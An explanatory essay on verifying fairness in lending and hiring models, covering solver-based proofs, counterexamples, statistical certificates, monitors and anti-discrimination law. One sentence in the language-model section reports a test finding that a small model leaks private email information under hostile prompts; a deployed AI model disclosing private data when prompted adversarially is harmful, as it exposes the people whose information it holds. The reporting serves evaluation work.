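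Verifying approval rates does not require naming each proxy, because a population model can include the links between race and all the inputs. But correcting a disparity may require making the protected attribute an input again. In the three-band example, the lender reached a ratio of 0.83 by using a lower cutoff for group B, and that rule fails the strict test.

### What a solver can prove about a conflict

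To prove that constraints conflict, the solver has to search for a model, whereas in ordinary verification the model is fixed and the solver searches for an applicant. For the three-band lender, the unknowns are the six yes-or-no decisions. The formula contains the three constraints and requires the rule to approve at least one applicant and refuse at least one. The solver returns *unsat*, which means no such rule exists. If the lender drops any one of the three constraints, the solver can return a rule from the table. Without monotonicity, for example, it can return a rule that approves only the middle band.

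*Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) uses a solver in this way to study voting-like procedures that should waste no opportunity to make people better off and give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. The researchers used Z3 to reduce the conflict to a minimal unsatisfiable set of 94 constraints, in which removing any one constraint removes the contradiction. They then checked the whole argument in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, so readers need not trust the solver or the encoding.

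A solver can also settle a question when nobody knows which answer to expect. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) is about dividing indivisible items so that nobody would envy another person's share if any one item were removed from it. The researchers encoded the claim that such a division is sometimes impossible, and the solver unexpectedly found a case where none exists.

A proof of this kind covers only the models that the formula describes. Six decisions are easy to search, but a neural network may have thousands of weights, and each choice of weights has to satisfy the constraints for every possible applicant. One can often avoid that search by reasoning about rates instead. Smola and Smola use a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear formulas, to map how much useful prediction is possible for a given amount of unfairness. They measure usefulness as the true-positive rate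 minus the false-positive rate. Unfairness is the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in those two error measures. They prove that, in each group,

usefulness ≤ unfairness / difference in base rates

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, a model that catches 80% of reoffenders and flags 20% of people who don't reoffend has a usefulness of 0.6. Its unfairness must be at least the difference in base rates times its usefulness, which is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18.

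The program chooses a separate, partly random cutoff for each group, so its solutions generally fail the strict individual test. Smola and Smola ran it on Adult, COMPAS and income data from California. Requiring exactly equal error rates reduced usefulness only for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

They also prove the theorem in the paper's title: if the two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of comparisons between them and still fail another one. This is a reason to distrust a fairness checklist, but the theorem relies on a very broad idea of unfairness, so the failed comparison might concern a combination of inputs that nobody has a moral reason to equalise. The theorem also doesn't cover individual or causal constraints.

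A solver cannot determine which constraint to give up. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* lists considerations that affect the choice, including the interests of the people involved, what they perceive as fair, and the law. Whether a change makes a lender fairer can also depend on the measure used. If the three-band lender approves the middle band as well as the high one, the ratio of the groups' approval rates improves from 0.5 to 0.625, but the difference between them stays at 30 percentage points.

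### Are the conflicts serious in practice?

Some researchers think the impossibility results matter less than they seem to, because hardly anyone needs rates to be exactly equal. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used a constraint solver to count the combinations of precision, FPR and FNR that match across two groups within a set tolerance. When the rates had to be exactly equal, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When the rates could differ by up to 10 percentage points, they found 199,314. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models were also approximately fair by supposedly incompatible measures.

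The solver counted sets of rates that are arithmetically possible, but a developer may be unable to train a model that achieves them. Bell and colleagues also used an integer program to select people from real records so that the three rates were close across groups. When they predicted employment in New York, where the base rates were 44% for women and 49% for men, this was possible for a selection of any size. For one Ukrainian school exam, with base rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys, it was impossible for every size. However, the program could use the true outcomes to select people, which a real model cannot do.

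How much a tolerance helps depends on the base rates. In the COMPAS example with equal precision and equal false-negative rates, the false-positive rates were 42% and 26%. Allowing precision and the false-negative rate each to differ by five points between the groups, in whichever direction narrows the gap, brings the false-positive rates to about 37% and 30%. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the same tolerance changes false-positive rates of 20% and 5% only to 16% and 6%. These results are consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

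Vidal and Ferry point out that a developer with several models of about equal accuracy can also choose one that meets further constraints. The accuracy lost by imposing domain rules varies between datasets, which suggests that this works better on some than on others.

A second reply is that the conflict comes from unjust data. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, imagine a world in which protected attributes have no effect on outcomes. Base rates in that world are equal, so the usual conflicts between group measures disappear. To approximate it, they adjusted the records and outcomes of 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin to remove the estimated effects of race. Lenders had approved 68% of White applicants and 49% of Black applicants. Models trained on the original data had gaps of 11 to 19 points on four group measures. After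 the adjustment, no gap exceeded 2.5 points, and the AUC barely changed.

Leininger and colleagues also measured these gaps on adjusted outcomes, so the improvement largely follows from the adjustment. They justify it by assuming that the whole difference in base rates comes from past discrimination and biased data collection. Even if that is true, past discrimination may have left some people less able to repay a loan today, and changing the data does not change their finances. One of their two methods replaces each Black applicant's figures with those at the same rank among White applicants, so two people with the same debts but different races can enter the model with different figures. The whole system, including the adjustment, can therefore fail the strict test even if the model alone passes it.

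Adjusted data can also hide a disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

A third reply is to change what happens to people the model flags. Chouldechova considers a policy in which a high-risk label lengthens a sentence by a fixed amount. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is that amount multiplied by the difference in their false-positive rates. With ProPublica's rates, a label that adds ten months lengthens these Black defendants' sentences by an average of 2.1 months more than those of their white counterparts. If the label adds one month, the difference is 0.2 months. Green's proposal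 to make high scores less damaging would reduce the harm by shrinking the penalty, although the error rates would stay unequal.

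## Whether the proofs cover real applicants and the models in use

Most of the inputs that a solver checks don't match any real person. The 1,000 borrowers in the German Credit dataset account for at most one in 435 billion of the combinations that its attributes allow. Solvers can also handle only certain kinds and sizes of model, and they cannot come close to handling the language models that some employers and lenders now use.

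### An 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week

Biswas and Rajan print one of Fairify's counterexamples in full. The solver took 21 seconds to find it for AC3, a network that predicts income from the Adult data. The counterexample is a pair of people whom the network classifies differently, although they match on twelve of their thirteen entries. Both are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week.

Biswas and Rajan describe the two people as differing in race, but they appear to differ in sex instead. The printed numbers fit the limits of the search region if the columns follow the Adult dataset's usual order, which starts with age. In that order, the ninth entry, the one that differs, is sex. Race is the eighth entry, which is the same for both people.

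People like this are possible but very rare, and a developer could reasonably reply that the model will never be used on them. The pair proves that the network's decision can depend on the attribute that differs, but not that the attribute changes the prediction for anyone aged 40.

A proof of fairness (an *unsat* answer) for the whole input space covers every real applicant within its limits, even if the space also includes unrealistic inputs. But those inputs make the proof harder to obtain, because the model fails if even one of them produces a violation.

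An analyst can add plausibility constraints to the formula to exclude unrealistic people, but these constraints can also exclude real ones. The strict form of individual fairness compares two copies of a person that differ only in sex, so it pairs every husband with a female husband. A rule against female husbands would remove all husbands from the check, which would then miss any discrimination involving them. Changing "husband" to "wife" in the second copy would be better, but the analyst would have to decide which attributes depend on sex.

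### How much of the input space gets an answer

Biswas and Rajan use "coverage" to mean the share of Fairify's regions that got an answer. The table shows the results after 30 minutes per network.

| Dataset | Networks | Regions | Share of regions decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 8 | 510 | 3% to 100% |
| German Credit | 5 | 201 | 1% to 100% |
| Adult | 12 | 16,000 | 0% to 4.6% |

Fairify's coverage was below 0.15% for ten of the twelve Adult networks. The violations it found are still valid, but it left more than 99% of the regions undecided.

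Fairify examines the regions in random order, so those it reaches are roughly a random sample. It tried 23 regions for AC3 and found violations in 16, which suggests that violations are common across the whole input space.

High coverage can mislead too, because Fairify counts a region as decided once it finds a single violation there. It decided all 201 regions for one German Credit network, GC3, but proved only six of them fair. In each of the other 195, it found one violating pair and did not establish whether the remaining combinations were fair. Kim and colleagues report that FairQuant, which keeps dividing such regions, certified 58% of the same network's input space.

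### Searching close to real data

*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents SViM, a tool that searches for realistic counterexamples in tree ensembles, such as boosted trees. Without guidance, its search on a model trained on the Adult dataset returned a man and a woman, both aged 86, who worked 99 hours a week without pay. Both were high-school graduates but had an education level of 16, higher than the 13 of a real person with a bachelor's degree.

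SViM can guide the search in two ways, one of which is to score each pair for plausibility. The thresholds in the trees divide each attribute into intervals, and SViM calculates the share of training records in each interval. It multiplies these shares across all the attributes of both people, and a mixed-integer solver searches for the violation with the highest product. For example, if 25% of people in the records are in their forties and 50% work about 40 hours a week, that combination scores 0.125. If 0.1% are over 80 and 2% work more than 55 hours, the score is 0.00002.

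SViM can also exclude combinations that never occur in the data. It uses the SMT solver Z3 to find boxes, defined by up to three conditions, that contain no training records. One such box might be "over 80 and working more than 55 hours". SViM then leaves up to 1,500 of these boxes out of its search.

Varshney and colleagues measured the distance from each counterexample's region to the nearest training record. It averaged 0.57 without guidance, 0.26 with the plausibility score, 0.31 with the forbidden boxes, and 0.17 with both. With this guidance, the Adult search returned two 46-year-olds who were self-employed and worked 50 hours a week.

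Even this pair is not fully realistic. Both people have a doctorate but an education level of 13, and one is a woman listed as a husband. The plausibility score does not reflect such contradictions because it is calculated as if attributes were independent. If 40% of records are of husbands and a third are of women, the calculation implies that 13% of the population are female husbands.

The plausibility score only influences which violation the solver returns, so *unsat* still means that there are none anywhere in the input space. Forbidden boxes remove part of that space, so with them *unsat* rules out violations only outside the boxes.

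One realistic pair doesn't show how widespread the problem is. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, May 2026) introduced XCount, which estimates how many regions of a tree ensemble's input space are affected. The trees' thresholds define the regions, and everyone in a region gets the same score. XCount counts a region if changing only the protected attribute can move a person into another region where the score differs by more than a chosen amount. In a small example, two trees split one attribute at 3 and 4 and another at 2 and 3. This gives three intervals per attribute and nine regions, two of which qualify.

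XCount's estimate is within 10% of the true count with at least 90% confidence, and users can choose stricter settings. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of its input space. That limit, like FairQuant's shares, would not measure harm to people, since most real applicants could fall in the affected 1%.

### Rare applicants are still applicants

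A strong argument against concentrating on typical people is that minorities and unusual cases fall in the sparse parts of a dataset, where models are least reliable.

SViM's plausibility score favors pairs from groups that are common in the training data. Suppose 85% of training records are of White people and 1% are of American Indians, and the analyst is checking for sex discrimination. The man and the woman in each pair have the same race, so the score is multiplied by that race's frequency twice. A White pair then scores 85 × 85, or 7,225, times as high as an otherwise identical American Indian pair. If the model discriminates in both cases, the solver will return the White pair.

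Forbidden boxes can be a more serious problem because they can exclude real applicants. If a dataset includes ten members of a small ethnic group, none of them over 60, the box "in this group and over 60" is empty. A proof that leaves out this box doesn't cover anyone over 60 from that group who later applies.

It seems safer to exclude only impossible combinations and to rank the counterexamples by plausibility. A developer can then start with the pair of 46-year-olds, and the proof still covers everyone else.

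### Which models are small enough

Fairify's benchmark networks have at most 318 neurons. FairQuant checked a network with 10,000 neurons, on which Fairify ran out of memory, but that network had a tiny input space. On a network trained on the Adult dataset, with 13 inputs and only 200 hidden neurons, FairQuant took eight minutes and left 75% of the input space undecided.

Verification takes more computation as the number of inputs grows because more combinations of input values could contain a violation. More neurons also add computation because interval bounds loosen from layer to layer, and an exact solver may have to check each ReLU both on and off.

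Tree ensembles are hard to check even when every tree asks a single question. Suppose a lender's model has four such trees:

- the first three add 3, 5 and 8 points for a "yes" to questions about the applicant's finances;
- the fourth adds −11.5 points for a woman and −10.5 for a man.

The lender approves anyone whose total is above zero. Sex can change the decision only if an applicant's other points add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do here. With three questions, a person can check all eight combinations by hand, but with 50 questions there are more than a quadrillion. Nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. Varshney and colleagues use this construction to prove that the verification problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of search problems with no known fast solution. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues had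 already proved this for trees at least three questions deep in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (2025).

These results concern the worst case, and Vidal and Ferry note that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice. In a tree, if the path to an end point never tests the protected attribute, either both people in the pair reach that end point or neither does. SViM gives the solver this fact directly, which speeds it up by letting it focus its search on the end points that only one of the two might reach.

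Varshney and colleagues ran 1,290 queries on models with yes-or-no outputs, allowing one hour per query on a single processor core. SViM answered all of them, while the tool by Ahmad and colleagues ran out of time on 205. The largest models had 800 trees, with an average depth of 4 or 5. The paper's abstract gives their depth as 8, but the list of test models includes that depth only for ensembles of 60 trees. For comparison, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a method that often needed more than ten minutes for 100 trees, even though it checked only small changes to a known image, which is an easier problem.

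Models of tabular data commonly have hundreds of trees, so this kind of verification can probably handle many of the models that lenders use. The research had funding from a foundation of the State Bank of India, whose analysts commented on it. Counting affected regions is harder than finding one violation. Naik and colleagues tested ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, and XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 cases within half an hour, compared with 721 for the next best method. XCount finished fewer than half of the cases when an ensemble had more than about 400 thresholds.

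### Statistical certificates for language models

An employer might give a résumé to a large language model and ask whether to interview the candidate. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why a full proof is not feasible for such a model. Verifiers that analyse a network's internals do not scale to this size, and their bounds become too loose to be useful. They also need the model's parameters, which many providers keep secret. Even without these problems, the model would almost certainly violate a strict constraint, because at least one of the enormous number of possible prompts would produce a bad answer.

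Chaudhary and colleagues therefore measure how often a model breaks the constraint. They credit an earlier paper from 2024, *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, with the first specifications of this kind for fairness. Applied to lending, the method has four steps:

1. Define a distribution of prompts. A template might describe a loan application with a random income, job and debt, plus a name and pronouns.
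2. Draw applications independently from this distribution, and write each one twice, once with a man's name and pronouns and once with a woman's.
3. Give both versions to the model and count the pairs that receive different recommendations.
4. Calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives the range of true violation rates consistent with that count.

If the model gives different recommendations for 5 of 100 sampled pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such violations is 1.6% to 11.3%. If the true rate were 11.3%, a sample of 100 would contain five or fewer violations only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 1.6%, a sample would contain five or more only 2.5% of the time.

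| Pairs sampled | Different recommendations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 3,700 | 0 | 0% to 0.1% |

The calculation requires independent samples from one fixed distribution, and it is easy to get the sampling wrong in an improvised script. Lumos is a programming language that handles the sampling. The user describes the possible prompts as a graph whose nodes might be facts or questions, and each run picks part of the graph and turns it into a prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues designed Lumos for many kinds of requirement, and their new results concern safety and privacy. For example, they found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under hostile prompts.

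A certificate of this kind is much weaker than a proof. With a violation rate below 0.1%, up to 100 of 100,000 applicants could still have received a different recommendation as the other sex. The bound also applies only to the chosen prompts. If real applicants write longer letters, or the lender rewords its instructions, the true rate may be higher. If the provider updates the model, someone has to repeat the test. At 95% confidence, up to one certificate in 20 will be wrong by chance.

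### Would any small change have done the same?

Even a correct bound may not be evidence of discrimination. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead kept the gender and reworded one sentence in each question, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time. A Clopper-Pearson interval for the first rate would run from about 13% to 17%. That would be a valid bound on how often the answers differ, but nearly all of the differences could come from the model's sensitivity to wording.

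Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every such test with a baseline of harmless edits. In their main version, a language model rewords the prompt while changing about the same share of the text as the gender edit did. When they applied this baseline to an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. If the tests used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six significant results.

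The method can still detect bias. In a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies, Yang and colleagues found a clear gender effect by looking at which way the guesses changed. Suppose an analyst relabels 100 male loan applicants as female and 15 decisions change. If eight approvals become refusals and seven refusals become approvals, the changes look like noise. If 14 approvals become refusals and one refusal becomes an approval, the model is probably treating women worse, even though the violation rate is 15% in both cases.

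A defender of the strict constraint could fairly object that a loan decision that depends on such noise is arbitrary, but arbitrary treatment is different from sex discrimination. A language model that picks its words partly at random can give two answers to the same prompt, so it can break the strict constraint without using sex. Comparing the probability of approval for the two versions would be more informative, and Dwork and colleagues' original definition of individual fairness allows this.

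### Checking decisions as they happen

Another approach is to check the decisions a model makes about real applicants. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025), by Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, describes monitors that raise an alarm when a deployed model has given two similar people different decisions. For each new applicant, the monitor searches past records for anyone within a chosen distance. It uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the model can be large or secret.

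Every violation such a monitor finds involves two real people, so the comparison never relies on an implausible applicant. But the monitor cannot raise an alarm until the second person arrives, and it may never find a close match for an unusual applicant. It also needs a measure of similarity. If that measure allows small differences in income, a fixed income cutoff can cause alarms, as with the relaxed form.

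A lender can check the strict constraint more simply. When a woman applies, the lender runs the model a second time with only the sex entry changed and compares the two decisions. If they match, the model satisfies the constraint for this applicant, and if they differ, a person can review the case. Two runs of the model take far less computation than a search of the whole input space. The main advantage of verifying in advance is that it can expose a problem before anyone applies.

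### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Applicants and regulators usually cannot verify a lender's model themselves, because the lender keeps it secret. If the lender runs the verifier, outsiders have to trust that the lender reported the result honestly and uses the verified model for its decisions.

FairProof, a system that Yadav and colleagues published in 2024, addresses both concerns with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers used in it. The lender first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. Each applicant then receives a decision and a certificate of how much their unprotected attributes could change without changing the decision, whatever their protected attributes. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the lender calculated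 both the decision and the certificate from the committed model.

FairProof certifies fairness around one applicant at a time, so it doesn't have to search the whole input space. But cryptography makes every calculation much slower, so the first experiments used small networks. Later cryptographic systems include OATH (2024), which proves fairness between groups, and FairZK (2025), which handles networks with millions of parameters by calculating fairness bounds from the weights and summary information about the inputs.

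These systems prove that the lender did the calculation correctly, but the lender may still have entered the wrong income for an applicant or chosen a weak constraint. A valid certificate can also be nearly useless for an applicant close to the approval threshold, because it may cover only people who are almost identical to them.

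## Whether a proof or a violation answers the legal question

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. In the United States, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, such as refusing to hire a woman because she is a woman. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than another without sufficient reason. The European Union's rough equivalents are direct and indirect discrimination. Verifiers check constraints that resemble both kinds, though neither match is exact. The strict form of individual fairness resembles disparate treatment, and the ratio of group rates resembles disparate impact.

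### Disparate treatment and the strict constraint

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described a test for whether sex caused a decision: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A solver that looks for two applicants who differ only in sex but receive different decisions applies this test to every possible applicant. In 1991, the Court held that a policy that explicitly depends on sex is disparate treatment even without malice. The case concerned a battery maker that had barred fertile women from jobs involving lead to protect their future children.

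A worker who sues must still show that the employer treated a real person worse. Fairify's pair of 89-year-olds may not match anyone who ever applied. European law is more flexible because the EU's Race Equality Directive also covers how a person "would be" treated. In *Feryn* (2008), a company director said publicly that the firm would not hire immigrants. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination even though no rejected applicant had complained.

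A proof is weaker evidence than a counterexample. An employer that rejects certain postcodes in order to exclude Black applicants is discriminating on purpose, but its model can pass the strict test. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had mounted its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, and under two metres up elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin. Such reasons might appear in emails or testimony, but a solver cannot find them in a model's weights.

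Some uses of a protected attribute are lawful. Regulation B, the US rule on credit discrimination, lets a statistically sound scoring system use an applicant's age as long as it doesn't count against people aged 62 or over. A credit model that used age in this way would fail the strict constraint. A solver could check a constraint much closer to the actual rule by looking for two applicants who differ only in age, where the older one is at least 62 and gets a lower score.

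### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, in 1991. A case has three stages:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice harms a protected group disproportionately.
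2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that does less harm and serves the employer's purpose, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

A group verifier helps with the first stage, but the second depends on facts about the job. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of requiring employees to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude many more women than men and is lawful only if business necessity justifies it. A solver could prove that the rule fails any chosen ratio, but that would not show whether the workers ever have to lift 100 pounds. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission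 (EEOC), writes that the central question for any screening device, including an AI one, is whether it measures what the job requires.

Verifiers may be more useful at the third stage. FairSquare's second hiring program, which gives more weight to experience, has a ratio of about 0.72, compared with 0.48 for the original, when both hire the same share of the majority. It still fails a threshold of 0.8, but it could be the alternative that a worker needs to win if its hires do the job as well as the original's. Showing that they do would require data on employee performance.

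The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow a smaller gap to count as adverse impact and a larger one not to. If a firm hires four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, but no smaller gap is possible with seven jobs and ten applicants of each sex. If another firm hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, but a gap of that size would almost never arise by chance among so many applicants.

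An employer that finds a low ratio may not be allowed to correct it. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex when they hire or promote. An employer therefore could not copy the three-band lender's lower cutoff for group B. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate would have been promoted. The pass rates failed the four-fifths rule, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough to justify discarding the results, and that doing so was disparate treatment.

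### The law changes while the model stays the same

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The stated reason is that fear of liability pushes businesses to balance outcomes by race instead of treating people as individuals. A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so agencies have acted through their own regulations and enforcement decisions.

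On December 10, 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money. The immediate effect may be small, because private plaintiffs had been unable to enforce these provisions since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, and the department called its own enforcement since then "minimal and sporadic". Unequal outcomes can still help to prove intentional discrimination under the new policy, so a verified gap in approval rates could remain relevant evidence. The Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change to its regulations in June 2026.

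The change in lending law affects credit models more directly. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule amending Regulation B, effective July 21. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, and it replaces earlier language about an "effects test". The bureau had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act.

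Suppose the three-band lender approves the top two bands, for a ratio of 0.625. Through July 20, 2026, the federal regulation included an effects test, under which the lender might have had to justify that gap. The regulation no longer included that test on July 21, but the model still passed the strict constraint and failed the four-fifths ratio, so a proof of either result would have remained correct.

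In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on June 9 that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the office would require plaintiffs to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and to identify an alternative that is equally effective for the employer, taking cost into account. On that reading, the second FairSquare program would help a worker only if it were also about as cheap and easy to run.

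The opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC has stopped its own disparate-impact investigations. This leaves such cases mainly to private plaintiffs. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in California allowed older job applicants to pursue a collective disparate-impact claim over Workday's screening software.

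The four-fifths rule may be rescinded. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, although other agencies could keep using them. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 on December 8 to rescind them. This needs confirmation, because NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) covers that day's meeting without mentioning the guidelines. NPR does report a 2–1 vote to stop collecting annual data on the race, ethnicity and sex of large companies' workers. Investigators had used the data to decide which employers to examine.

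States have moved in different directions. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with a law that drops this duty and applies from January 2027 (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new law also drops annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping requirements, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict anti-discrimination rules, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* warns that banks will find it hard to comply with both sets of requirements. A national lender may therefore need to verify one model against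 several constraints, depending on where each applicant lives.

### The EU's duty to examine the data

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats most AI systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Their providers must examine training and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

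This duty resembles the view that a proof should include the training data, but the Act requires an examination rather than a proof. It doesn't specify a fairness measure or an acceptable gap. A provider could use Meyer and colleagues' method to show that 5% of its credit decisions would change if 1% of the labels were wrong, but the Act has no threshold for deciding whether 5% is too many.

Comparing groups often requires knowing people's ethnicity, religion or health, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. As passed, the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions include:

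- other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough;
- the provider limits reuse of the data, controls access to it and doesn't pass it to others;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
- the provider records why it needed the data.

Checking the strict constraint does not require data on real people's ethnicity, because the solver generates hypothetical applicants. Verifying a group rate for a realistic population usually requires such data, at least to build the population model.

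These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Existing bans on discrimination apply in the meantime, whether or not a decision involves AI.

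### Can software make a judge's comparison?

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) examines how European courts decide discrimination cases. It finds that the law largely leaves judges to decide which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be and what evidence is good enough. The Court of Justice has used phrases such as "considerably smaller percentage" without defining them numerically. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to qualify for protection against unfair dismissal. The Court thought that this difference did not appear large enough on its face, but added that a smaller gap might count if it persisted for a long time, so no single threshold could reproduce its reasoning.

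Wachter and colleagues conclude that software should supply evidence rather than verdicts. They propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard measure. An analyst subtracts a group's share of the accepted applicants from its share of the rejected ones. The analyst repeats this within categories that might explain the gap and averages the category results, weighted by the number of people in each.

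Suppose a university has two departments:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's share of rejections | Women's share of admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Department 2 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 60% | 35% |

The overall disparity is 25 percentage points, but the disparity within each department is zero, so the conditional disparity is also zero. Kusner and colleagues disagreed with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann about whether choice of department excused the gap at Berkeley. The measure gives a judge both results, but the judge still has to answer the same question here. Amazon later included the measure in SageMaker Clarify, its software for checking models for bias.

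In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) argue that some biased algorithms are directly discriminatory under EU and UK law, contrary to the common assumption that they mainly discriminate indirectly. Direct discrimination requires no intent and allows few justifications. In those cases, it mostly doesn't matter how large the gap is or whether the employer had a good reason.

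One of the leading British cases shows why the strict constraint would not be enough. In 1985 a couple named James, both aged 61, went to a public swimming pool that was free for people of pension age. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so only Mr James had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination. If a model received "has reached pension age" as an input, a verifier that held this input fixed while changing sex would find no violation. To detect the discrimination, it would have to let pension status change along with sex, as a check of counterfactual fairness does.

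Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) also compared fairness measures with the Court of Justice's reasoning, in a paper subtitled *Why the Law is Not a Decision Tree*. Like Wachter and colleagues, they warn against reducing the law to a fixed procedure. This is a convincing objection to automated verdicts but a much weaker one to using a solver to produce evidence, since courts already use statistics without letting them decide the case.

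### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and foreign nationality raised the score. Amnesty International described the system in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for this and other misuse of nationality data.

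Each kind of check could have revealed part of the problem:

| Check | What it could have shown | What it would have left untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only nationality never changes who gets reviewed | two identical applications, with only the foreign parent's sent for review | inputs that carry information about nationality |
| A lower income never raises the score | extra scrutiny of poorer parents | whether officials had a good reason for it |
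| Dutch and foreign parents face review at similar rates | the size of the gap | what caused the gap and whether it was justified |
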